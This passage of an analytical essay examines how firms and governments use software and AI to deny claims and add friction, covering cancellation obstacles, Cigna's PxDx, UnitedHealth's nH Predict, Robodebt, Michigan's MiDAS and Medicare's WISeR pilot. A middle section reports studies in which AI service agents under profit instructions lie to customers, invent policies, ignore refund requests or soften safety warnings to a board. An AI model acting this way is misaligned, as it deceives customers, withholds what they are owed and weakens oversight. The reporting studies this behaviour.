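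Brot-Goldberg and colleagues also inferred from patients' and doctors' choices that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. This is the weakest part of the case for prior authorization, because it treats giving up as a sign that the drug was worth little to the patient. Ordeals rest on the same assumption, but the US disability office closures mostly deterred people who would have qualified. The savings themselves are much better established. An insurer that dropped every check would probably have to charge more, and some of the extra money would pay for brand-name drugs that patients could replace with cheaper ones at no loss.

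### Why competitors don't remove the friction

A company that makes leaving easy is unlikely to win many customers from one that doesn't. Suppose two video services both charge $15 a month, and one adds a simple cancel button. It immediately loses the money it was getting from people who stayed by mistake, and gains only new customers who compare how hard it is to leave before they sign up. Most people can't make that comparison, because they see the cancellation process only when they try to use it. Prime's sign-up page on phones said "Don't worry, cancel anytime" under the button, but any competitor could print the same sentence.

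Customers partly expect to forget to cancel. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which people were less likely to take out a newspaper subscription if it would renew automatically. But knowing that they tend to forget doesn't help them choose between two companies whose subscriptions both renew automatically. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) models customers who know exactly what a service is worth to them and know that remembering to cancel takes mental effort. In this model, the company still makes money from accidental renewals. Competition may then push companies to use that money to lower their advertised prices, which makes it even harder for an honest competitor to match them.

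Insurance buyers would need to know how often each insurer refuses the treatment they will need, usually before they know what that treatment is. KFF publishes denial rates for marketplace insurers, but its *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* (2025) notes that public data include little about the reasons. An insurer might have a high rate because it refuses necessary care or because its doctors submit sloppy bills. Employers choose the insurer for many workers anyway.

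Competition does more to reduce friction that customers meet often. A shopper who waits weeks for a refund on a pair of shoes can buy the next pair elsewhere. A customer who cancels is already leaving, so the company has less goodwill to lose by making it difficult, although it still has some if the customer might come back.

### Telling cheap service from deliberate obstruction

A company with a long phone queue may want customers to give up, or it may just be saving on wages. But if the same company answers sales calls in one minute and cancellation calls in forty, a general wish to save money doesn't explain the difference. The gap between one or two clicks to join Prime and six to leave is similar but weak evidence, because companies have an ordinary reason to make buying easy.

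A firm's stated goal may not show whether its cancellation process is unfair. Amazon's documents said Iliad was meant to improve its "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel", which would also describe a fair attempt to offer people a better deal. A monthly subscriber who accepted the offer to switch to annual payment would have saved about $41 over a year, and a student might have saved more. *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement Highlights Ongoing Focus*, by lawyers at Katten, notes that such tactics are fairly common in face-to-face sales, but it describes the evidence on cancellation as much stronger than the evidence on sign-up.

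Customers' later behavior is more informative. If people who abandoned a cancellation had accepted a discount and kept using the service, the offers persuaded them. People who left the cancellation process without choosing to stay, and then didn't use the service for 90 days, probably got lost, got distracted or thought they had cancelled. A company can see this in its own records, and if it then keeps the process unchanged, it does so deliberately.

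Internal tests can provide similar evidence. The FTC alleges that Amazon tried clearer sign-up pages each year from 2018 to 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and executives reversed the changes. A fall in sign-ups does not prove that the lost customers had been confused, since a plainer page may also attract fewer willing buyers. But staff wrote in a 2020 memo that such changes would reduce membership to "intentional and genuine members", and that the projects always ended up low on the priority list for this reason. Amazon's executives testified that they did not believe the pages were deceptive and that they worked constantly to improve them.

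Amazon's customers could end up confused without anyone at the company intending it. According to the FTC, Amazon judged the Prime team by the number of subscribers and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. The design team could recommend clearer pages, but the Prime team controlled them.

For insurers, comparable evidence would be several years of denials and reversals, broken down by treatment and reason. An insurer that keeps refusing the same scan after repeatedly losing appeals over it knows that it is denying care it should cover and saving money on the patients who don't appeal.

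If customers start using AI agents, a company that made cancelling or claiming hard only to save on wages would probably welcome complete, correctly filled-in requests that its staff can process quickly. A subscription company that gets 70% of its revenue from customers' inattention would lose most of its income if every customer had an agent checking for unused subscriptions, so it would have a strong reason to make cancelling hard for the agent too.

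## How AI lets firms deny, deflect and delay more cheaply

Friction also costs the company that imposes it money, because someone has to check the claim, write the refusal and answer the phone when the customer complains. The argument that AI will greatly increase friction depends on four premises: friction is profitable, the cost of staff has limited how much of it companies impose, AI removes most of that cost, and neither customers nor the law will stop companies from using AI this way. Subscription services' earnings from customer inertia are good evidence that friction can be profitable, though a shop that wants its customers back has less to gain from it. The other premises are harder to judge, and it helps to work out when refusing a valid claim is profitable.

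### The arithmetic of refusing

Suppose a company receives a valid claim worth *V* and considers refusing it anyway. Refusing costs *k*, mostly in staff time. A share *a* of the people it refuses appeal, a share *r* of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the company *m* to handle. If it counts only its own money, the company gains by refusing when

*V*(1 − *a* × *r*) > *k* + *a* × *m*

The left side is what the company keeps on average, and the right side is what refusing costs. For a $500 claim with *r* = 0.9, *k* = $5 and *m* = $100, the company spends $5 to keep $500 if nobody appeals. Each percentage point of people who appeal costs it $5.50 per claim, on average: $4.50 in claims it has to pay after all and $1 in handling. Refusing is therefore profitable until about 90% of people appeal.

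If a firm had to pay a $500 penalty for each refusal reversed on appeal, only about half of the people refused would need to appeal before refusing a $500 claim became unprofitable. But if people appealed as rarely as patients in marketplace health plans do, about three times in a thousand refusals, the penalty would have to be about $183,000.

AI can lower both *k* and *m*. Lowering *k* makes little difference to large claims. Even if each refusal cost $50 instead of $5, refusing the $500 claim would still be profitable until 82% of people appealed. But no company would spend $50 to refuse a $30 claim, while at $5 per refusal it would keep nearly $25. Cheaper refusals therefore matter most for small claims, which people also have the least reason to contest.

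Reducing the company's cost of handling appeals matters more for large claims. If software cut *m* from $100 to $10, refusing the $500 claim would be profitable even if everyone appealed. One valid appeal in ten would still fail, saving the company an average of $50 per claim, while refusing the claim and handling the appeal would cost only $15.

Even at $50 a refusal, the model implies that companies should refuse nearly every large claim, and they don't. Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to standard Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Something besides staff costs must have been holding insurers back, so removing those costs may increase refusals less than the model implies.

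The model leaves out several things that could restrain companies from refusing claims. A company often doesn't know which claims are valid when it refuses them. It may lose customers, or the employers who choose plans for them, and it may face regulators and class actions. Employees may object to refusing people they think are in the right. An insurer that only administers an employer's plan doesn't keep the money saved by refusing claims, because the employer pays them. Of these restraints, AI most clearly weakens staff objections, since it can replace the people who would object.

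The model understates the gain from some refusals because it assumes that a successful appeal costs the company the full *V*. That is true of a refund, and delaying a $500 refund by two months earns the company only about $4 in interest at 5% a year. But a patient who leaves a nursing home because her insurer has stopped paying may never receive the rest of her care, even if she wins her appeal two months later, and the insurer then doesn't have to pay for it.

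### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") is software that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check whether it covers a test or procedure for the diagnosis on a claim. If Cigna doesn't, the software marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs off. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica revealed the system and reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At $200 an hour, each refusal would use about seven cents' worth of a doctor's time.

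Software that only matches codes had already cut the cost of refusing this kind of claim to almost nothing. AI makes more difference where the work involves reading medical records, writing explanations or dealing with appeals.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of using its PxDx tool "to deny thousands of claims en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna says the tool checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures, speeds up payment to doctors and involves no AI. It also points out that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Even so, the patient may still get the bill.

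Cigna also disputes that PxDx played any part in refusing some of the plaintiffs' claims. The judge accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that it did, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can't easily prove that PxDx was involved, because they see the refusal letter but not the process behind it.

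In March 2025 the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead because Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to try again (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025).

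Another named plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the six. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked for a 29 October 2026 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

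### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict projects how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought in 2020. The families of two patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the projection in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, denies this. It told Becker’s, which quoted it in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

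The strongest public evidence against that answer is a reported staff target, which would make the projection more than a guide, whoever formally makes the decision. The health news site STAT reported that managers wanted patients' stays kept within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target was an average over many patients, stays longer than projected would have had to be offset by shorter ones.

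A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cited this finding as a reason to let the plaintiffs see documents from before and after the change. The finding alone doesn't show that the tool caused the rise, since management and policies may have changed at the same time.

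The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) described a social media post that had just revived the claim. The figure comes from an allegation by the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth that over 90% of the refusals people appealed were reversed. Few people appealed, and those who did probably had unusually strong cases.

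In the remaining part of the lawsuit, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what it expected to save by buying naviHealth, and how it rewarded and disciplined staff. The company doesn't have to reveal the source code or the data. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027.

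The plaintiffs argue in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance that was worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. Damages would then depend on how many people bought the plan, not how many appealed, so low appeal rates would no longer protect the company. UnitedHealth wants to reply that the law bars challenges to prices filed with a regulator, and in August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether it had raised this defence too late.

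### What other insurers use AI for

In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, surveyed 93 large health insurers in 16 states and found that 84% were using AI for some operational purpose. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that 37% of the insurers used it for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, the wider process of checking whether care is appropriate.

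These figures don't show whether AI refused anything, because they count an insurer that uses it only to approve routine requests the same as one that uses it to find grounds for refusal. Approvals are easier to automate, since most requests succeed anyway, and instant approval would spare patients a wait. Mello and colleagues also expect AI to help insurers write clearer refusal letters, which would make appeals easier.

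They worry, though, that cheaper review also makes it cheaper to refuse or delay care, and that a doctor who reads an AI's summary of a case may start reviewing the case with an answer already in mind. Tools that learn from an insurer's past refusals may also repeat its mistakes. Mello and colleagues say there is still little evidence on how well any of these tools work. According to KFF, insurers denied about one in five marketplace plan claims in both 2023 and 2024, which gives some reason to doubt that refusals have surged. But two years is a short period, and a steady overall rate could hide more refusals of one kind and fewer of another.

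### Chatbots between customers and staff

Most people meet automated friction in customer service. By 2022 all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and about 37% of the US population had dealt with one, according to the CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance*. A bank saved roughly $0.70 each time a chatbot rather than a person handled a conversation. Complaints to the CFPB describe what it called "doom loops". One person, chased for a debt he said he didn't owe, tried a debt collector's online chat, which kept prompting him to log in to an account he didn't have. Another couldn't get past a virtual assistant on the day a credit card payment was due, and expected a late fee.

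The CFPB raised the possibility that some firms replace staff with software on purpose, because software may be less likely to waive a fee or negotiate. It offered no evidence that any particular firm had done so, and saving $0.70 a conversation is enough to explain the chatbots. But the two motives lead to different behaviour once a company knows that its chatbot is leaving customers with avoidable fees. Suppose a bank charges a $30 late fee. If more than one chatbot conversation in 43 ends in a fee that a human would have prevented, the bank earns more from those fees than it saves in wages. A bank that only wanted to cut costs could send anyone with a payment due that day to a person, and it would lose less than a dollar each time. If the bank's records show the problem and it still leaves those customers with the chatbot, it is choosing to keep the fees.

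Many firms measure their chatbots by the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. Firms could tell these customers from those whose problems were solved by checking whether they came back a week later with the same problem.

In 2023 a bank could often truthfully say that its chatbot couldn't do more. That excuse is weaker now, because an agent with the right tools can look up an order and issue the refund itself, so the company's instructions determine much of what happens. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026), a simulation of complaint handling, illustrates ordinary instructions. Its service agent may promise refunds only when the company's record supports them, and compensation only when the company was at fault and the customer's loss was significant. These rules are a reasonable guard against false claims,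 but the company keeps the record, and some people who complained to the CFPB were disputing what it showed.

### Agents told to protect the company's money

Researchers have tested what AI agents do when their instructions conflict with what the customer is entitled to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in the role of service agents handling requests such as refunds, subscription cancellations and insurance claims. Each model first answered a neutral question about whether the customer qualified. The researchers then told the agent to avoid the cost by any means available, without telling it to lie. They scored only the cases where the model had answered the first question correctly, so that a false denial was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

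Under this pressure, GPT-5.5 never made a false statement, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in about 53% of cases. The average was about 25%, and it rose to 69% when the researchers explicitly told the agents to deny the claim and give a false reason. Inventing a policy was the most common tactic in most of the areas tested. Lies worked more often on trusting customers, but the customers were also AI models, so this is weak evidence of how easily real people would be fooled.

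Few companies would write an instruction as blunt as the one in this test, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often agents lie to real customers. It also counts only false statements, so it misses cases where an agent withholds a refund without saying anything false.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Customers demand refunds, and the model's score is the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in six runs of a version called Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned in writing that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because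 there was no clear penalty.

This is the refusal model with the appeal rate set to zero, and the agent chose to refuse without anyone telling it to. The simulation rewards refusal because only money counts toward the score. A real company would also lose some customers and receive complaints, but if it judged its agent only on refund costs, it would give the agent much the same incentive.

Milder instructions may also affect models' judgements. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models internal safety reports from a fictional maker of cleaning products, each containing a worrying sign and a company expert's reassuring explanation. Some prompts added that the model's primary objective was to maximise profitability, but warned it not to miss serious risks. This addition raised the share of assessments that accepted the reassurance by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share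 that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three models barely changed, and two shifted by more than 15 points.

So's experiment was about warnings inside a company, not the treatment of customers. Refund decisions could plausibly drift in a similar way, because customers' complaints are often ambiguous too. A zip that breaks after two months, for instance, could be faulty or just worn. But this is untested, and newer models may drift less. In a small follow-up, letting the most affected model reason for longer cut its shift from about 20 points to 3.

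### Friction fitted to the person

The refusal model used one appeal rate for everyone, but a company that could predict who will appeal would make more money. Suppose half its customers appeal 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that the $500 penalty for reversed refusals applies. Refusing every claim would lose the company $5 per claim on average, so the penalty would deter it from doing that. Refusing only claims from customers who seldom appeal would earn it $395 per refused claim.

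AI makes this kind of prediction easier because it can draw on a customer's past conversations as well as payment history. It could also vary the friction by customer, asking one for an extra document and paying another at once. Mello and colleagues describe tools that help doctors and hospitals identify the refusals most likely to be overturned. An insurer could use similar predictions to choose refusals that are likely to stand.

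All of this is conjecture. The arithmetic shows that a company would gain from tailoring friction to each person, but not that any company does. Customers would struggle to notice, since each sees only her own treatment. To detect it, a regulator would have to compare how the company handled similar claims from people who had and had not appealed before, using records that only the company holds.

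## How governments automate burdens, and how they remove them

Wrongly refusing a claim helps a government agency's budget, even though the agency makes no profit. The agency also has powers that companies lack. Claimants can't go to a competitor, and the agency can often take what it thinks they owe directly from their wages or tax refunds. Software changes an agency's costs much as it changes an insurer's. The agency can accuse someone at almost no cost, but the person still needs as much time as before to respond.

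The process usually starts when software finds a mismatch between two records about the same person, such as the income she reported to the benefits office and the income her employer reported to the tax office. An officer could ring the employer and ask why the records differ, but an automated system sends her a letter with a deadline. If she doesn't disprove the mismatch in time, the agency treats her as owing money. The agency learns very little from her silence, because people who have moved house or lost their payslips are as likely to be silent as people who cheated.

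### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services did this on a large scale with a scheme known as Robodebt, developed to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Tax records gave a person's earnings for a whole year, but welfare payments depended on earnings in each fortnight. The department spread the yearly total evenly across the year, compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefit, and based a debt on the difference.

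In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student with no earnings claims it for 13 fortnights, then finishes her course, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She has followed every rule. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, and at that income the benefit would have been only $100. By this calculation, she was overpaid $400 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and owes $5,200. A second claimant earned $2,000 a fortnight while claiming, reported none of it, and then had no work for the rest of the year.

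| | Earned while claiming | Earned afterwards | Real overpayment | Debt found by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $0 | $26,000 | $0 | $5,200 |
| Man who hid his earnings | $26,000 | $0 | $6,500 | $5,200 |

Averaging gives the right result for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can't distinguish the student from the cheat, because their yearly totals are identical. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, wrote in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He raised the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

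Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average debt was up to about A$4,300 per person. A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the way the department averaged income was neither accurate nor lawful.

The scheme continued for years after people had spotted the fault. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019. In between, a tribunal repeatedly rejected the method, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Winning there cancelled only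 that person's debt, so the department could go on averaging other people's income.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated accusations of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases, and by August 2015 the system had produced more than 50,000 fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the state's first review found 93% of them wrong, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives 93% as the error rate only for findings that no human had reviewed. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which suggests roughly four in five of all findings were false.

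MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, some from as early as 2007, so people had to defend themselves with paperwork they had little reason to keep. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines were added automatically, Bridge Michigan reported in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some of those people sued in 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

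Both systems predate today's language models. Robodebt's central error came from simple division of yearly income totals, and a language model given the same totals would do no better. A model could help by reading payslips, but someone would still have to collect them, and the department had left that to the people it was accusing.

### Paying companies to review Medicare requests

The most closely watched current programme uses AI. Traditional Medicare rarely made doctors ask permission before treating someone. In 2023, less than 1% of spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, required this prior authorization, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey,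 Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), will run until the end of 2031. Each state has one technology company handling the reviews. Doctors can skip the request but face a review later, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025).

Because of the change, Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours driving to get one injection, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. He had been going to Oklahoma City every three months for an epidural for his back pain. In February he made the two-and-a-half-hour trip and learned on arrival that he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

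CMS pays the companies a percentage of what Medicare saves through their reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20%, according to Courthouse News. At that rate, a company would earn up to $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. If the patient appeals and wins, the company loses its payment for that case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says the pay is calculated from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". By that description, a company would also earn nothing if the doctor corrected the request and Medicare then paid.

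CMS also cuts the pay of companies with low scores for speed and accuracy, but only by 5–10%, according to a CMS guide that EFF obtained. A company that would earn $10 million from justified refusals could refuse 50% more, take the full 10% cut and still earn $13.5 million, as long as the extra refusals stood. The score alone is therefore too weak to offset the incentive to refuse too much. The stronger restraints are appeals, corrected requests and the risk that CMS withholds payment or removes the company.

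EFF sued for the programme's records in March 2026 and has published them in batches. The first batch, released in September, included a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects an answer within 72 hours. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. Some refusals may have been correct or caused by doctors' mistakes with a new procedure, so the count doesn't show how many patients should have had the treatment.

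On 27 October EFF released more than 800 further pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes what they contain:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days.
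- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all by late February.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions".
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said the faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS later required Virtix to produce a formal correction plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

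Most of these failures could have happened with any new software. The public knows little about what the AI does in these reviews, so WISeR is at least as much a test of a rushed launch and an unusual contract as it is of AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't finished and that the company would approve every request until it was. Even so, one medical provider who complained about the company waited over six weeks for a tracking number, while patients' operations were cancelled.

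CMS has a serious case for the pilot. Yaver (2026), who criticises the programme in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, acknowledges that traditional Medicare rewards unnecessary treatment by paying doctors for each service. To counter that incentive, WISeR uses companies that earn more when they refuse payment. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or of little value, and says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the aim was "protecting patients and Medicare dollars". The letters also show that CMS was watching the companies, and they don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

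The pilot reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use hardly changed for services that CMS had planned to include but left out, so the pilot probably caused the fall. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) points out that the records also include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

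Neprash and Barnett can't say whether the missing care was wasteful. The drop in care was largest in the first three months and then shrank. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the companies may have worked through their backlogs. In either case, some of the early drop may have been delayed care rather than savings. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

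Congress may still end the pilot. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on 11 December 2026.

### Proving work for Medicaid

From 1 January 2027, 44 states (counting Washington, DC) must apply Medicaid's new federal work rules to many adults, according to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*. A person must show 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity, show an income of at least $580 a month (80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25), or qualify for an exemption. States must check at least every six months, and Indiana and New Hampshire will check quarterly. Under Arkansas's earlier version of the rule, most of the people who lost coverage had never filed a report.

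This time states must, where possible, use data they can already get before they ask people for documents. Some are linking Medicaid to food stamp records and private payroll services, according to California Insider's *How states are implementing Medicaid work requirements*. Someone on a large employer's payroll may never have to do anything. Matching is hardest for gig workers, seasonal workers and employees of small businesses, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. A cleaner with five private clients could work 100 hours a month without appearing in any of the databases.

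People who are ill face a similar problem. Until the end of 2027, they can exempt themselves from Medicaid's work requirements by signing a statement that they are "medically frail". From 2028 they can do so only once, and after that the state must find evidence in the previous 12 months of medical claims, according to California Insider's *Five takeaways from new Medicaid work requirements*. If it finds none, the person must supply medical documents. Someone whose depression keeps her away from doctors would have no claims, and would have to see a doctor to prove that she is ill.

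Six states plan to use AI for tasks such as processing documents or comparing data from different sources, KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements* reported. Maryland and New Mexico plan to use it to analyse claims data. Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma plan to have it deal directly with people on Medicaid and help them find and upload the right documents.

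These uses carry different risks. If a state uses AI only to find people in claims data who should be exempt, the people it misses are no worse off, since the state would have asked them for documents anyway. If software misreads a payslip and the state rejects it without human review, the person who sent it could lose her coverage. A chatbot that helps people upload documents carries a risk between these two. It could do some of what the phone staff did in the Pennsylvania food stamp trial, but it could also tell an exempt person that she has to work.

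There is little evidence so far. Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, on 1 May 2026, and Georgia has had its own rules since 2023 (George 2026, *How to Meet the Medicaid Work Requirement*). 80 Million's *The Clock is Ticking on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Implementation* called for states to publish, in a standard form, how many people lose coverage because of paperwork. Without those figures, a state could present a fall in enrolment as evidence that ineligible people had left.

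The work also falls to agencies that are already behind. *A Guide to Reducing Coverage Losses*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning US think tank, warns that many states have long call-centre waits and slow applications, and that the same law requires some people to renew twice as often. Money is less of an obstacle to building the data links. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing the systems and 75% of running costs, according to CBPP's *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*.

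### Removing the paperwork

The same data matching can spare people from having to claim or renew benefits. An agency that already holds someone's payroll records can renew her benefit without sending a form, so she can't lose it by missing a deadline. But automatic enrollment can also bring in more better-off people, as in Indonesia.

An agency that knows only some of the answers can fill those in and leave the rest to the applicant. In the experiment that helped low-income students apply for financial aid, tax preparers' software copied many of the answers from the family's tax return. The families also had a person helping them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-filled answers. A pre-filled form can also mislead. If it shows last year's income and the applicant has since lost her job, she has to notice the mistake, and she may assume the government's figure is the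 official one.

Governments can remove some burdens outright if they can find them. Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation and Governance Lab helped create AI tools for searching legal requirements. Under an executive order, New York State is using them to review the reports, councils and task forces that its laws require. Daniel Ho, who directs the lab, said in The New York Times' *Fax and Telegram?* (2026) that some of the reports matter even if few people read them, while others are relics. So people still have to decide which requirements to drop.

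This is a good task for AI because an official can keep any useful report that the software wrongly lists. But the time it saves is civil servants' time, and claimants benefit only if the state uses it to answer phones and process claims. The Times described the project in July 2026, as it was starting, and gave no measured results.

### Who has to act when the data disagree

No set of records will be complete, so a state also has to decide what happens to people it can't match. Suppose 100,000 people are subject to a work rule and the state's data show that 80,000 meet it. Of the other 20,000, 18,000 also meet it or are exempt, and 2,000 don't. If the state asks all 20,000 for proof and half of the 18,000 fail to provide it, the state removes 9,000 people who are entitled to coverage along with the 2,000 who aren't. If it instead keeps everyone unless it has evidence against them, it removes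 nobody by mistake but pays for the 2,000 who aren't entitled.

Better data reduce the harm at stake in this choice but don't settle it. If the state could confirm compliance for another 10,000 people, it would still remove 4,000 entitled people by sending the letters. Federal law requires states to verify compliance, so they can't presume it permanently, but they may choose not to remove anyone for non-compliance until 30 June 2027. A state that took this option could still send its letters, then phone a sample of the people who don't reply to find out how many were working all along.

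It also matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. People accused by Robodebt or MiDAS had to find the evidence to clear themselves, and often paid in the meantime. Under WISeR the patient waits, while the company that wrongly refused her request loses only a fee, and only if someone gets the decision reversed. If an agency had to confirm a mismatch with the employer before sending a demand, it would bear more of the cost itself and have a reason to stop using a method that kept failing. In Michigan, two hours of an officer's time on each of the 50,000 fraud findings, at $50 an hour, would have cost $5 million, a quarter of the later settlement.

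## What users' agents can do about friction now

Insurers, banks and government agencies automated their side of disputes years before most customers could automate theirs. Customers began to catch up in autumn 2026, when Meta and OpenAI released agents that ordinary people can direct.

### The agents on offer

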